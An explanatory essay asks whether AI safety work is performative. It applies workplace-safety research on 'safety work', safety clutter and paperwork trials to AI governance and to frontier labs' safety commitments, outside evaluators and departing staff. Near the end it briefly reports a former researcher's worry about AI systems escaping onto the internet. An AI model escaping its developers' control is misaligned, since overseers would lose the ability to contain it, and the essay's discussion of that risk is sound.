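# The Charge That AI Safety Work Is Performative, and Its Effect on Safety Investment

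## What it means to call safety work performative

Performative safety work, or safety theater, shows concern or compliance but does little to prevent harm. The complaint is often made about construction sites and airports, and people who build, test and govern artificial intelligence now make it about their own field, where companies test models for dangerous abilities, publish reports on the results and write rules for what they will do if the results are bad. Whether the complaint is right affects how much money and time such work deserves, and which parts of it deserve the most.

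Before starting a job, crews on Australian worksites do a "Take 5", in which they pause and look for hazards. Many employers want a written record of it. *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to workplace inspectors, describes how an apprentice can end up filling in the form in the truck while the others set up the job, then collecting everyone's initials. As they sign, someone may notice a hazard the apprentice wrote down. The speakers thought it more likely that completing the form had become the task, though the filed form would look the same in either case.

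### Where the words come from

"Security theater" is the older phrase, for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. Glaskowsky (2008), in *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, credited it to Bruce Schneier, a writer on cryptography and security. Schneier's examples in *Beyond Security Theater* (2009) include the guards who check photo ID in office buildings and the National Guard troops who stood in US airports after September 11, 2001 with no bullets in their guns. He took the feeling of security seriously and thought leaders should address it directly, but he objected to theater because it uses up resources that could do more good elsewhere. His 2003 book *Beyond Fear* had already laid out a five-step analysis of whether a measure works and is worth the trade-offs, and he meant the label as the result of such an analysis.

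The term "safetywashing" is modeled on "greenwashing", which describes companies presenting themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. It spread through online forums on AI safety, where one participant recalled hearing it among AI ethics workers in 2018. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave the term a narrower meaning, in which developers misrepresent gains in capability, or what a model can do, as progress in safety. A commenter on *beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to the comparison with greenwashing. The commenter argued that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to show that a company is doing it wrong. This is a fair objection to loose use of the word, but it is weaker when a company makes a specific claim that other people can check,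 such as a better score on a safety test.

### Safety work and operational safety

The distinction that matters most here comes from *Safety work versus the safety of work* (2019), by the safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan. They define safety work as activities whose main purpose is to manage safety. Operational safety, which they also call the "safety of work", is an outcome, the prevention of injury. An organization can do a great deal of safety work and have little operational safety. It can also have good operational safety with little safety work, as when an experienced crew has good tools and writes nothing down.

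In the 2020 talk, Rae said a job's safety depends on the environment, the people nearby, how the workers do the task, and their tools. Risk assessments, training sessions and injury statistics can make a job safer only by changing one of these. Rae and Provan sort safety work into four kinds, which apply to AI fairly well.

| Kind of safety work | What it does | On a worksite | In AI, by analogy |
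|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Affirms that the organization values safety | A "safety moment" at the start of a meeting | A statement of safety principles |
| Demonstrated | Proves safety to outsiders | A method statement kept ready for an inspector | A published report on a model's tests |
| Administrative | Sets and follows rules | Updating the risk register | A sign-off procedure before release |
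| Physical | Changes the work environment | Shoring up a deep trench | A filter that blocks weapon-making instructions |

One activity can belong to several kinds. Looking around for hazards may change how a crew does the job, while recording the Take 5 shows someone else that the crew looked. The hostile blog post *smoke screen safety* accepts that many safety activities add nothing of value, but criticizes the scheme because none of its four kinds is about helping a person deal with risk. A supervisor's unrecorded talk with a nervous new worker is indeed hard to classify.

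Rae and Provan's boldest claim is that safety work "is primarily a performance rather than goal-directed behavior." They allow that it may also prevent injuries, but hold that this is only part of its purpose. They argue that operational safety is extremely hard to demonstrate, so organizations use evidence of the work in place of evidence of the outcome. A manager who cannot show that a training course prevented injuries can still show that everyone attended. This does not require bad faith, and Rae and Provan think an organization may need the performance even when it prevents no injuries.

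The 2019 paper is a theoretical model. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) provided some observational evidence in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*. They interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months and added more than 240 hours of field observation. They found an absence of work by these professionals aimed at reducing risks to workers, and the professionals often could not state an objective for a given task. The sample was small, and two of the three researchers had devised the categories they were applying. Those two are less sweeping on their podcast than in print. *Safety Culture in the News* (2020) quotes them as saying that much of what people do in the name of safety probably has some effect, "but we don't know which bits".

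### Tracing the steps to the point of risk

Rae asks of any activity through which steps it would change what happens at the point of risk. The induction that new workers attend on their first day, for example, is supposed to change what they know, which is supposed to change how they act and therefore how safe the job is. People can disagree about any of these steps. A supporter of written method statements believes that the document will change someone's behavior on site, while a skeptic replies that workers don't read it, so the first step fails. Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware store. Rae said he had never met anyone who could explain how the safety moment leads to a physical change in the workplace.

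The same question applies to the main types of AI safety work:

- An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do.
- In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or misbehave.
- A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent or limit harm from a system in use, such as a filter or an access limit.
- A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or to a halt. Some companies call theirs a responsible scaling policy.
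- A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.
- In an external audit, people from outside the company examine its systems or check its claims about them.

An evaluation prevents harm only after several steps. The test has to detect an ability that would matter outside the laboratory. Someone has to bring the result to a person with the authority to delay a release, and that person has to act on it, say by ordering a safeguard. The safeguard then has to stop a real user. A filter already in operation needs only that last step. A system card published on launch day can affect that launch only if having to write it made the developer examine the model more carefully beforehand. Otherwise it can only influence later launches, if readers press the company to do better.

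An activity can prevent harm through a long chain of steps, and even a short chain can fail, as when a filter misses the requests it is meant to catch. A plausible answer to Rae's question shows how an activity could prevent harm, but not that it does. The question is most useful for finding activities whose own advocates have no answer.

### Two gaps between rules and results

Sociologists use "decoupling" to describe a mismatch between an organization's stated policies, its daily practice and its results. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a 2012 paper by Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, distinguishes two forms. In a policy–practice gap, people do not follow a written rule. In a means–ends gap, they follow it, but it does not achieve its purpose. Bromley and Powell think that means–ends gaps have become the more common and more consequential form, and that scholars had overlooked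 them.

Fairness testing, which checks whether an AI system treats some groups worse than others, is an example of the policy–practice gap in AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. A few of these studies looked at finance, human resources and healthcare, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already apply. Organizations there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. The gap may have narrowed, since many practitioners in studies published after 2023 describe established procedures for such tests. However, most of this evidence is what practitioners told interviewers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, and only two ran controlled experiments.

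Safety benchmarks, standard tests that score a model, illustrate the means–ends gap. Developers run them and publish the scores, but Ren and colleagues found that many of these benchmarks largely track general capability. A score can therefore rise because the model has become more capable, with no separate gain in safety.

Public pressure helps explain why the means–ends gap would spread. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) draw on Bromley and Powell to argue that once outsiders demand transparency, ignoring one's own policy looks like a moral failure. Organizations therefore implement their policies, but it is harder for outsiders to see whether the policies work, particularly where outcomes are difficult to measure. Ali and colleagues consider AI ethics a good candidate for this means–ends decoupling. Bromley and Powell expect that as organizations try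 to monitor activities whose effects are unclear, their internal structures will become more complex, and they will reform constantly and divert resources from core goals.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) takes the idea furthest. It argues that a company could have internal safety teams, carry out red-teaming, evaluations and responsible scaling policies in full, and still drift toward failure, because the organizational habits that cause the drift operate through these processes. The argument is based on a pattern found in three past technological disasters. Those cases are a reason to look for the pattern in AI companies, but they don't show how often completed safety processes fail there.

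### What counts as investment, and who counts as a practitioner

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and testing time that an organization gives to safety, along with the delays it accepts. Delay is easy to overlook because it appears in no budget, but it may be what managers mind most. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, observes that organizations often see risk assessment as adding cost, delaying projects and slowing product improvement, and that incentives therefore push effort away from it.

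Investment is an input, and it can grow while operational safety stays the same or even declines. Rae described supervisors who had once spent the whole day with their crews and now spent half of it on paperwork, much of it safety paperwork. An accountant would record more safety work, even though the crews had lost half of their supervision.

Some spending is hard to classify. Developers commonly fine-tune a model, or train it further, to suit users' preferences. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) points out that this makes the model less likely to produce toxic language, a common measure of safety, but also more capable in general, which can make it more dangerous. A company that counts the whole cost as safety spending overstates what it has given up for safety.

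A practitioner is anyone whose job is to build, test or govern AI systems, including engineers, red-teamers, policy staff, outside auditors and officials who examine models for a government. Most research covers a narrower group. Deng and colleagues included only studies with participants from industry, and just nine of the 161 studies had participants from Asia. The studies most often explored fairness testing, making models interpretable, and documentation. Their findings may not hold for the smaller number of people who test the most advanced models for catastrophic risks.

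### Four charges behind one word

Someone who calls an evaluation "theater" may mean any of four things, and evidence that settles one of them can leave the others open.

The most basic charge is that the promised work is not done. A company promises a test, then skips it or gives it to people who do not know how to run it. Staff lists, dated test logs and records of computing time can settle whether this happened. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, notes that critics call the gap between AI principles and daily practice "ethics washing", meaning the promotion of an ethical image for the sake of reputation. That phrase also makes an accusation about motive, but a test can also be missed because a small team has too much to do.

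The charge may also mean that people do the work but it cannot change a decision. Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on ethics at technology companies, and found that product launches dominated the companies' priorities. Concerns that might have delayed a launch were at risk of going unaddressed. They also cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure counts auditors who have had this happen, perhaps only once, and does not measure the share of recommendations that companies ignored. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes some corporate governance of AI as "ceremonial activity", but adds that individuals with discretion over how to interpret a policy can sometimes turn it into real change, even without formal power. The most informative cases are those in which a bad result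 arrived before a launch and the record shows what the company then did.

A third possibility is that the work measures the wrong thing. A company's willingness to act on its results doesn't answer this charge. If a benchmark score mostly reflects capability, a developer that holds back a model until the score improves may release a more dangerous model, believing it to be safer. Testing the charge requires comparing the measure with real harm or, where harm is too rare to count, at least with general capability. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly says that safety has to improve relative to capability and that researchers have to measure both.

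The last charge is about the purpose of safety work. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, worries that governments and corporations dominate the enthusiasm for AI safety, and that AI safety may give exploitative and harmful AI "a veneer of safety". Internal messages and budgets could show what a company wanted from its safety work, but not what the work did. A filter that a company installs to satisfy a regulator blocks the same requests as one it installs out of conviction, although the company may be quicker to remove it once the regulator stops asking.

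## The view that safety work is mostly paperwork

Many organizations that use AI buy or adapt a model for hiring, customer service or fraud checks. Their safety work is largely AI governance, meaning the policies, reviews and records a company uses to try to control how its staff build and use AI. Some of the harshest criticism of AI governance comes from people employed to do it.

### Policies without controls

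*Why Your AI Governance Program Is Failing* (Shah, 2026) draws on Shah's experience building governance programs at three companies. Each company already had a framework on paper, but nobody enforced it or measured its effects, and developers had not accepted it. In one of Shah's examples, a 14-page acceptable use policy sits unread in the company wiki while developers use ChatGPT to write production code. Teams assess a model's risks only once, at launch, and 18 months later the assessment is out of date because engineers have fine-tuned the model three times and found new uses for it. In Shah's experience, most organizations don't know how many models they run, so they can't tell which ones still need review. The risk register may be kept in the engineers' task tracker, with severity labels that give the board no reason to act.

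Shah proposes backing every rule with a technical control. If a policy bans personal data in prompts, software should strip the data out before a prompt reaches the model. If a policy requires a person to approve high-risk decisions, the system should not proceed until someone does. Similarly, if engineers can release a model without a review committee's approval, the committee can only advise them.

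A newsletter article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, makes a similar complaint about records. In its example, a company's internal AI assistant correctly answers a question about executives' pay for an employee who has no right to see the data. The company's log includes the question and answer, but not which data the system retrieved, whether the employee had permission, or whether any policy check ran. The article recommends recording all of these, along with the exact model and settings in use at the time.

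Both critics stand to benefit if companies take their advice. Shah ends by inviting companies that are building governance programs to get in touch, and ISACA sells training and certificates to auditors. Neither reports how many incidents a company had before and after taking the advice. Still, an auditor could check most of Shah's complaints fairly quickly by asking for the list of models, the date of each model's last review, and an example of a release that the committee stopped.

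Survey figures give some evidence that the problem is widespread. A 2025 survey by the consulting firm BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review, with 1,221 respondents in 70 countries, found that 85% were putting a responsible AI program in place, up from 52% in 2022. The share with a fully mature program rose only from 16% to 25%. By subtraction, the share with a less mature program grew from 36% to 60%. BCG concludes that many companies are "chasing the label, not the substance". However, nearly a third of the programs were less than a year old, and a new program can be immature without being a sham. The figures are also self-reported, and they depend on BCG's definition of maturity, which includes the kind of testing that BCG's own tools perform. BCG's article on the survey recommends two of those tools by name.

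Shah and BCG both want companies to do more. Shah's remedies include a registry of models, repeated risk assessments and rehearsals for AI incidents. The problem they describe is mostly that companies don't follow their own policies. Workplace safety researchers have studied companies with nearly the opposite problem, where people follow a great many rules that give them little protection.

### How safety clutter builds up

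In 2018 Rae, Provan and two colleagues named this problem "safety clutter", meaning accumulated safety procedures, documents and roles that do not contribute to operational safety. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter* (2026), explain the three mechanisms that the 2018 paper identified:

- Duplication means that several activities serve the same purpose. A supervisor on one construction site described a crew that sat through identical hazard information in three meetings on the same day, for the same task.
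- Generalization means that a rule spreads beyond the work it was written for, as when office staff have to follow the protocols of high-risk field crews.
- Over-specification means that a simple precaution acquires more and more detail until it becomes a burden.

Safety paperwork that goes unread can lead companies to add more. Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people from across the Australian construction industry for *Decluttering Safety*. A union representative complained of 32-page method statements and admitted to forgetting the contents after about five pages. An employers' representative said that because nobody read such documents, companies had added the Take 5 card, which covers the same hazards.

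Rae and his colleagues traced the build-up to two asymmetries. Adding a safety task is easier than removing one, and accidents or outside pressure often prompt additions, while hardly anything prompts a review of what could be removed. The standard of proof differs too. According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, a trade article on this research, none of the organizations in the study demanded evidence before adding an activity. A manager who removes one gets little credit for the time saved and has to worry about blame. A regulator told Lim and colleagues that companies keep old procedures because they fear being held accountable if they change one and an accident follows.

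External audits add to the paperwork. One contractor counted nine audits in 20 days, and another dealt with four or five auditors a year who disagreed about what the company's system should contain. Contractors and other construction firms helped fund this research, and half of the interviewees came from contractors, who would gain from lighter requirements. But the union representatives, who have little reason to want weaker protection, made many of the same complaints.

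Paperwork can grow in AI governance for similar reasons. A team may answer the same questions about one model for an internal board, a client and a regulator. A company can reuse a questionnaire written for a lending model on a tool that summarizes meetings. Some laws, such as New York City's hiring-audit law, require a published document, which a company can produce without changing the system it describes. These are analogies, since the research on clutter comes mainly from construction and similar work.

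### What clutter costs

The most obvious problem is lost effort. A contractor told Lim and colleagues that in some weeks administration took about 70% of the working time, leaving the rest for looking at the site. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026), which summarizes the work by Raheemy and colleagues, mentions a participant who spent more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms before work could start.

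Cynicism is harder to measure. An electrician in the same study said of the paperwork, "I do not believe any of these help us be safe." One of the contractors in the Australian interviews considered the loss of trust the worst harm, because the documents make skilled workers feel that the company thinks it knows their job better than they do. Workers who have learned to ignore useless forms may well ignore one that matters.

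Cynicism leads to surface compliance, in which people complete the paperwork without doing the work it describes. A contractor described workers who click "yes" for every precaution on a list, and guessed that about half the time some of those precautions were missing. In their 2020 talk to inspectors, Provan and Rae described field crews who said they reported only the incidents they couldn't hide. A manager who trusts such records will think the site is safer than it is, and could be worse off than a manager with no records.

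This evidence is mostly testimony, although Raheemy and colleagues also spent about 200 hours watching work on 11 sites. They say nobody has yet shown that clutter causes serious injuries. They also say clutter depends on how people carry out an activity, so the same briefing before a job can be useful on one site and a waste of time on another. Complaints are therefore an uncertain guide to what should be cut. PSNet's *Identifying safety practices perceived as low value* (2023) summarizes a survey in which British and Australian health staff often named paperwork and duplication as low value. They also named intentional rounding, in which nurses visit each patient at set times, although these visits are much closer to the point of risk than paperwork is.

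### The Woolworths trial

The Australian supermarket chain Woolworths has tried removing safety paperwork. Its injury figures had not improved in five years, and it wanted to test an approach called Safety Differently, which puts more trust in front-line workers and less in compliance. Oberg's *The Woolworths Project* reports the trial, which she led as a doctoral student at Griffith University from September 2015 to October 2016.

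The study covered 30 stores in the Brisbane area, divided into three groups of ten. The control stores changed nothing. The second group could drop any safety procedure that state or federal law did not require, and the researchers otherwise left them alone. The third group had the same freedom, but their leaders also attended three workshops and followed a program for managing the change. The main item stores could drop was the "safety pack", a monthly bundle of department checklists, team activities and legal duties such as fire evacuation. Of the 20 stores allowed to drop it, 19 did.

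Oberg and an assistant collected 546 staff surveys, 550 emails from store managers and 270 observations, and Woolworths supplied injury records for the trial year and the year before. Staff in both trial groups rated their managers higher on empowering people. Staff in the workshop group felt more in control of safety than staff in either of the other groups. Lost-time injuries, which keep someone off work, fell significantly only in the workshop group (p = .03, d = .86). If nothing had really changed, chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme about 3% of the time. The difference was .86 standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above .8 large.

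Oberg reports no significant change in injuries at the stores that dropped the paperwork and had no workshops. These stores come closest to testing the removal of paperwork on its own, and they show no clear benefit to safety. They also don't establish that removal was harmless. A comparison of two groups of ten has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it reaches about 1.3 standard deviations, so a moderate rise in injuries could have gone undetected.

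The result for the workshop group has several weaknesses:

- Oberg does not describe random assignment, and her lists suggest that the researchers grouped stores by area. Sunnybank and Sunnybank Hills were both control stores, for instance, and both Browns Plains stores were in the workshop group. The groups may therefore have differed from the start in their staff, buildings or area managers.
- It is unclear whether the p-value compares the workshop stores with the control stores or with their own previous year. In a simple comparison of two groups of ten, a difference of .86 standard deviations would give a p-value of about .07, above the usual cutoff of .05. If the test was a before-and-after one, an unusually bad first year could explain part of the fall.
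- Oberg argues that extra attention cannot explain the result, because the researchers carried out the same research activities in every group. But only one group had the workshops.
- She considers under-reporting plausible, though she saw no noticeable sign of it. Stores had a motive, since one of the complaints she collected was that injuries counted against bonuses.
- Woolworths paid for Oberg's scholarship. Her supervisors were Sidney Dekker, a leading advocate of Safety Differently, and Rae, and both had a hand in the 2018 paper on clutter.

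The minimum legal requirements, including the duty to report accidents, also stayed in force throughout. The trial therefore compared having a company's extra procedures with not having them, and could not show what happens when a store stops managing safety.

Store managers who no longer had to chase signatures said they spent more time talking with staff about safety. Stores also turned to the company's safety specialists more often, and Oberg found that the specialists had to work well beyond their defined role. She recommended a shorter safety pack that kept the team talks, along with more workshops and training for the specialists to become coaches. These changes would have reduced Woolworths' paperwork, but perhaps not its safety budget.

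The injury figures seem never to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Safety after neoliberalism* (2020), Dekker cites his own book for the trial and concedes that successes of this kind "seldom meet criteria for published 'evidence'". In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) surveyed the research behind Safety Differently and related movements and found no peer-reviewed experiment showing that they reduce injuries. Cooper is a consultant in conventional safety management and so something of a competitor, but a single published trial showing fewer injuries would easily refute his finding. Five years later, Lim and colleagues still described the consequences of removing supposed clutter as "empirically untested".

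The trial gives reasonable support to the idea that some paperwork can be dropped. When store managers could choose, nearly all gave up the safety pack, and injuries did not visibly increase. The trial does not support cutting safety effort, because injuries fell only in the group that received more help.

### Whether the result extends to rare, severe harm

Supermarket injuries are frequent and mostly minor, so a year of records can show a change. Many of the harms that AI governance addresses are rarer and worse. A stronger retail experiment helps show why that difference matters. For *Is This Really Kneaded?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2026) persuaded a German bakery chain to remove two of its 22 checklists from a randomly chosen half of its 145 stores. Staff had rated both as slow to fill in and of little value. Sales rose by 2.7%, with no increase in food waste, theft or bad reports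 from undercover shoppers. RFBerlin's summary of the trial, *When Checklists Backfire*, reports that departures fell by 35% among trained workers and store managers but rose by 20% among untrained workers, who may have relied on the checklists for structure. The company later brought back one of the checklists, which passed information from one shift to the next.

The trial did not measure injuries, but Friebel and colleagues set out a simple model of when removing a checklist pays. The gain from removal is

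c + θ − mpk

where c is the time the checklist takes, θ is its indirect cost (such as resentment), p is the probability of a problem that would go unsolved without the checklist, k is what that problem would cost, and m is the probability that the checklist catches it.

Suppose a checklist costs a store €1,000 a year in time and resentment, and catches half of the problems it targets. If the problem has a 10% chance of happening each year and costs €2,000, the checklist prevents €100 of loss a year on average, and the store gains €900 by dropping it. Now suppose the problem has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year and costs €100 million. The checklist then prevents €5,000 of loss a year on average, so dropping it is a bad decision. Yet if 20 stores dropped it for a year, there would be a 99.8% chance that none of them had the problem, and the researchers would then report a saving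 and no harm.

Fewer minor injuries do not necessarily mean fewer serious ones, because serious injuries can have different causes. Raheemy and colleagues cite research that traces most serious injuries and deaths in construction to work plans that were missing or ignored, and to missing or inadequate controls on the most dangerous hazards. AIHS reports that they consider it clutter in any setting to treat the overall injury rate as a reliable guide to the risk of serious injury. On that view, a drop in lost-time injuries at ten supermarkets is weak evidence about the risk of a death there, and even weaker evidence about the risk of a catastrophe elsewhere.

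Cooper argues that formal safety management systems are vital for preventing rare disasters. The main example is the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010. The official commission found that BP had no effective system of this kind before the accident. This is weaker evidence than it appears because, as Cooper notes, such systems were missing across the US offshore industry. Their absence therefore cannot explain why this well blew out and others did not. An investigation after one disaster also can't show which documents would have prevented it, and a company could fill a system with forms that nobody reads.

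A company that uses AI could test paperwork aimed at common faults much as the bakery did. If its chatbot gives customers wrong answers every day, the company can drop a form in half of its teams and count the errors. It can't do this for a leak of medical records that might happen once in a decade, so the case for removing a document there has to rest on Rae's question of how the document would change what happens at the point of risk. If nobody reads the risk register and writing it changes no decision, it won't prevent either a rare disaster or a common mistake. But counting how often staff open a document isn't enough to judge it, because an emergency plan also goes unread until someone needs it.

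## The view that safety commitments are publicity without restraint

Companies that build the most advanced AI models face a different accusation from the one about unread forms. Critics say that Anthropic, OpenAI and their rivals get publicity by warning of catastrophe and promising to be careful, but give up nothing. This accusation contains two arguments, which need different evidence. The first, about motive, is that companies talk about safety because it sells their products, distracts from harms they already cause, or wins them laws that hurt competitors. The second, about power, is that motives hardly matter because nobody outside a company can make it keep its promises.

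Critics often combine a charge about companies' motives with one that does not depend on motive. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, contends that the more immediate danger is letting AI's builders choose the rules they will live under. His title accuses the companies of using doomsday as cover, but the danger he describes would exist even if their warnings were sincere.

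The dispute intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called in an essay for the industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI models, endorsed the idea.

### Advertising, distraction and regulatory capture

Fear of AI can work as advertising for it. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander sums up this view, which he goes on to attack, as the idea that a product smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to run your office. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the two companies saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed money before selling shares to the public.

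Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called the remedies Amodei offered with his warning "relatively toothless". Amodei wanted the leading companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to their models, and to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Legum found it unclear what such access would mean in practice, and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own development. He also reported Altman's statement on September 11 that OpenAI would not go public that year after all, because of everything happening with AI safety. This fits poorly with the charge that OpenAI raised the alarm to sell its shares, since by his account safety concerns delayed the sale, though Altman may have had other reasons to wait.

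The distraction charge is that talk of existential risk draws attention and money away from present harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that such talk was once again pushing aside dangers that exist today. She gave the example of military AI, saying "these systems are already used to kill people." AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argues in a position paper that a risk of human extinction "dwarfs the significance of all other problems", so people who accept it will direct resources there. The paper cites OpenAI's grants for research on controlling superhuman AI. The charge assumes that the attention and money would otherwise have gone to present harms. That is plausible for newspaper space, but a company that closed its grant program might just as well spend the money on training models.

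The most common version of the argument about motive is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets control of its own regulation and uses it for its own benefit. Suppose a law required every developer to pay for $20 million of outside testing before each release. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04% of that revenue on testing one release, while a start-up with $15 million in the bank could not release anything. The big company might gain from the law even if the tests were useless.

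Roger McNamee, a venture capitalist whom Legum quotes, thinks something like this explains the autumn's warnings. Chinese companies had released models that did much of what Claude and ChatGPT do at a fraction of the cost. In his view, Anthropic and OpenAI were "in a panic mode" and wanted the government, in the name of safety, "to ban the competing open source products".

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's AI adviser and still co-chairs his science council, has made the charge from inside the government. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. He makes a better argument when he takes the companies at their word. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he asked why a company that wants to slow down needs Washington's permission.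 According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), he would rather make companies pay for harm their products cause than have officials approve models in advance.

Critics also make this charge in antitrust terms. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit production, so companies that want to slow down together may need an exemption. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published by the conservative site The Patriot Post, includes a demand to stop asking for one "so you can form a cartel".

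Trump went further and denied the danger. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, describes a day of posts in which Trump called AI risk a hoax and asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports his claim that he is a sufficient guardrail himself. The capture charge doesn't depend on any of these claims, because a company can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one.

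The companies' conduct is some evidence for capture, but it has other explanations. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia organized an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mike Masnick noted on Techdirt that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. OpenAI and Google signed days later, after their absence had drawn attention. Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, still had not signed. Restrictions on such models would fall on its competitors, which fits the capture charge. But someone who sincerely feared misuse might take the same position, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once its files are public.

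Regulation does not suit every large AI developer. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that Meta has set up four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and plans to spend $65 million in 2026. Particular rules might still suit Anthropic or OpenAI.

The accusers have interests too. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups promote the claim that AI safety is a "psyop" because they want AI left unregulated. Musk used that word about Coxon's resignation before he came to agree with Amodei, and SpaceX sells computing capacity to Anthropic. Almost everyone in this argument stands to gain or lose money from its outcome, so pointing out one side's interests does little to settle the argument.

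### Who decides when to stop

*A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism* (Freese, 2026) criticizes safety commitments without addressing companies' motives. Under a typical safety framework, the company that develops a model also defines the danger threshold, judges whether the model has crossed it, bears the cost of stopping and decides what happens next. Freese prefers such commitments to none, and accepts that they may work well while safety and profit favor the same decision. When the two conflict, the public is relying on the company's restraint. For Freese, a safety mechanism exists only when somebody can enforce the safe outcome against the company's wishes.

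An example with invented numbers shows why this matters even for an honest company. Suppose a delay would cost it $500 million, and launching on schedule has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in harm. The expected harm is $2 billion, so the company should wait. But its own losses might stop at $20 billion, when it goes bankrupt. Its expected loss from launching would then be only $200 million, less than the cost of the delay, so it will launch if it counts only its own losses.

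A company that counts everyone's losses will wait if its staff estimate the risk correctly. If they put the chance at 0.2% instead, the expected harm falls to $400 million and the company also launches. The staff could underestimate the risk without lying, because they have little data on such rare events and know what a higher number would cost their employer.

The product liability that Sacks favors would give courts some power over the company and might deter careless launches. But in this example, courts could make the company pay for at most a tenth of the harm, and only after the harm was done.

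Outside evaluators can take over part of the judging. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access close to that of its own risk teams. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and internal tools, and METR will publish its own risk assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

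This partly answers Legum, who had wondered the month before what employee-like access would look like. It answers Freese less well, because METR can tell the world that a model has crossed a threshold, but Neely describes nothing that would let it stop a release. Freese's argument is conceptual, however. It shows that a company could ignore its own threshold, but Freese cites no case of a company breaking its promise.

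### What departing staff saw and what they feared

People who have worked on safety inside these companies can say more about how such decisions are made. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic, a direct competitor. As he left, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, so its usage records could confirm or refute that complaint. More broadly, Leike feared that OpenAI was not on course to solve the hardest safety problems in time.

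In 2017 Page Hedley, then OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, told executives how a coalition of AI laboratories might avert an arms race. Hedley later told The New Yorker, in a passage Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to other questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one man's memory of a conversation nine years ago, but he was describing something he heard himself.

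On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Frazier and Adler (2025) discussed why companies don't protect their models better against theft. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, answered that a company's safety practices are "absolutely not what they would choose if they didn't have competitors". He said companies look for measures they hope are effective enough, and cheap enough to let them keep their lead, because they believe they would lose their influence without it. Adler calls this "regretful racing". He also distinguishes safety from "brand safety", which keeps a chatbot from offending customers but does little about serious harm. His account of how companies reason draws on his time at OpenAI, while his worries about AI systems escaping onto the internet or helping terrorists make weapons were forecasts.

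The departures of 2026 include people from Anthropic, which has made safety central to its reputation. Mrinank Sharma, who led its research on safeguards, resigned in February and wrote in a public letter of repeatedly seeing "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions." The letter gave no example of a decision that went wrong, so an outsider can't check the claim the way Leike's complaint could be checked against records. Sharma also expressed fears about several connected world crises, not only AI.

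These former staff are a selective sample. People who are content tend to stay and say little, and some who leave can't speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Others presumably signed. The former staff's accounts fit the argument about power better than the argument about motive. Leike, Hedley and Adler all recall people who cared about safety and lost to commercial pressure, which would be surprising if the company only pretended to care.

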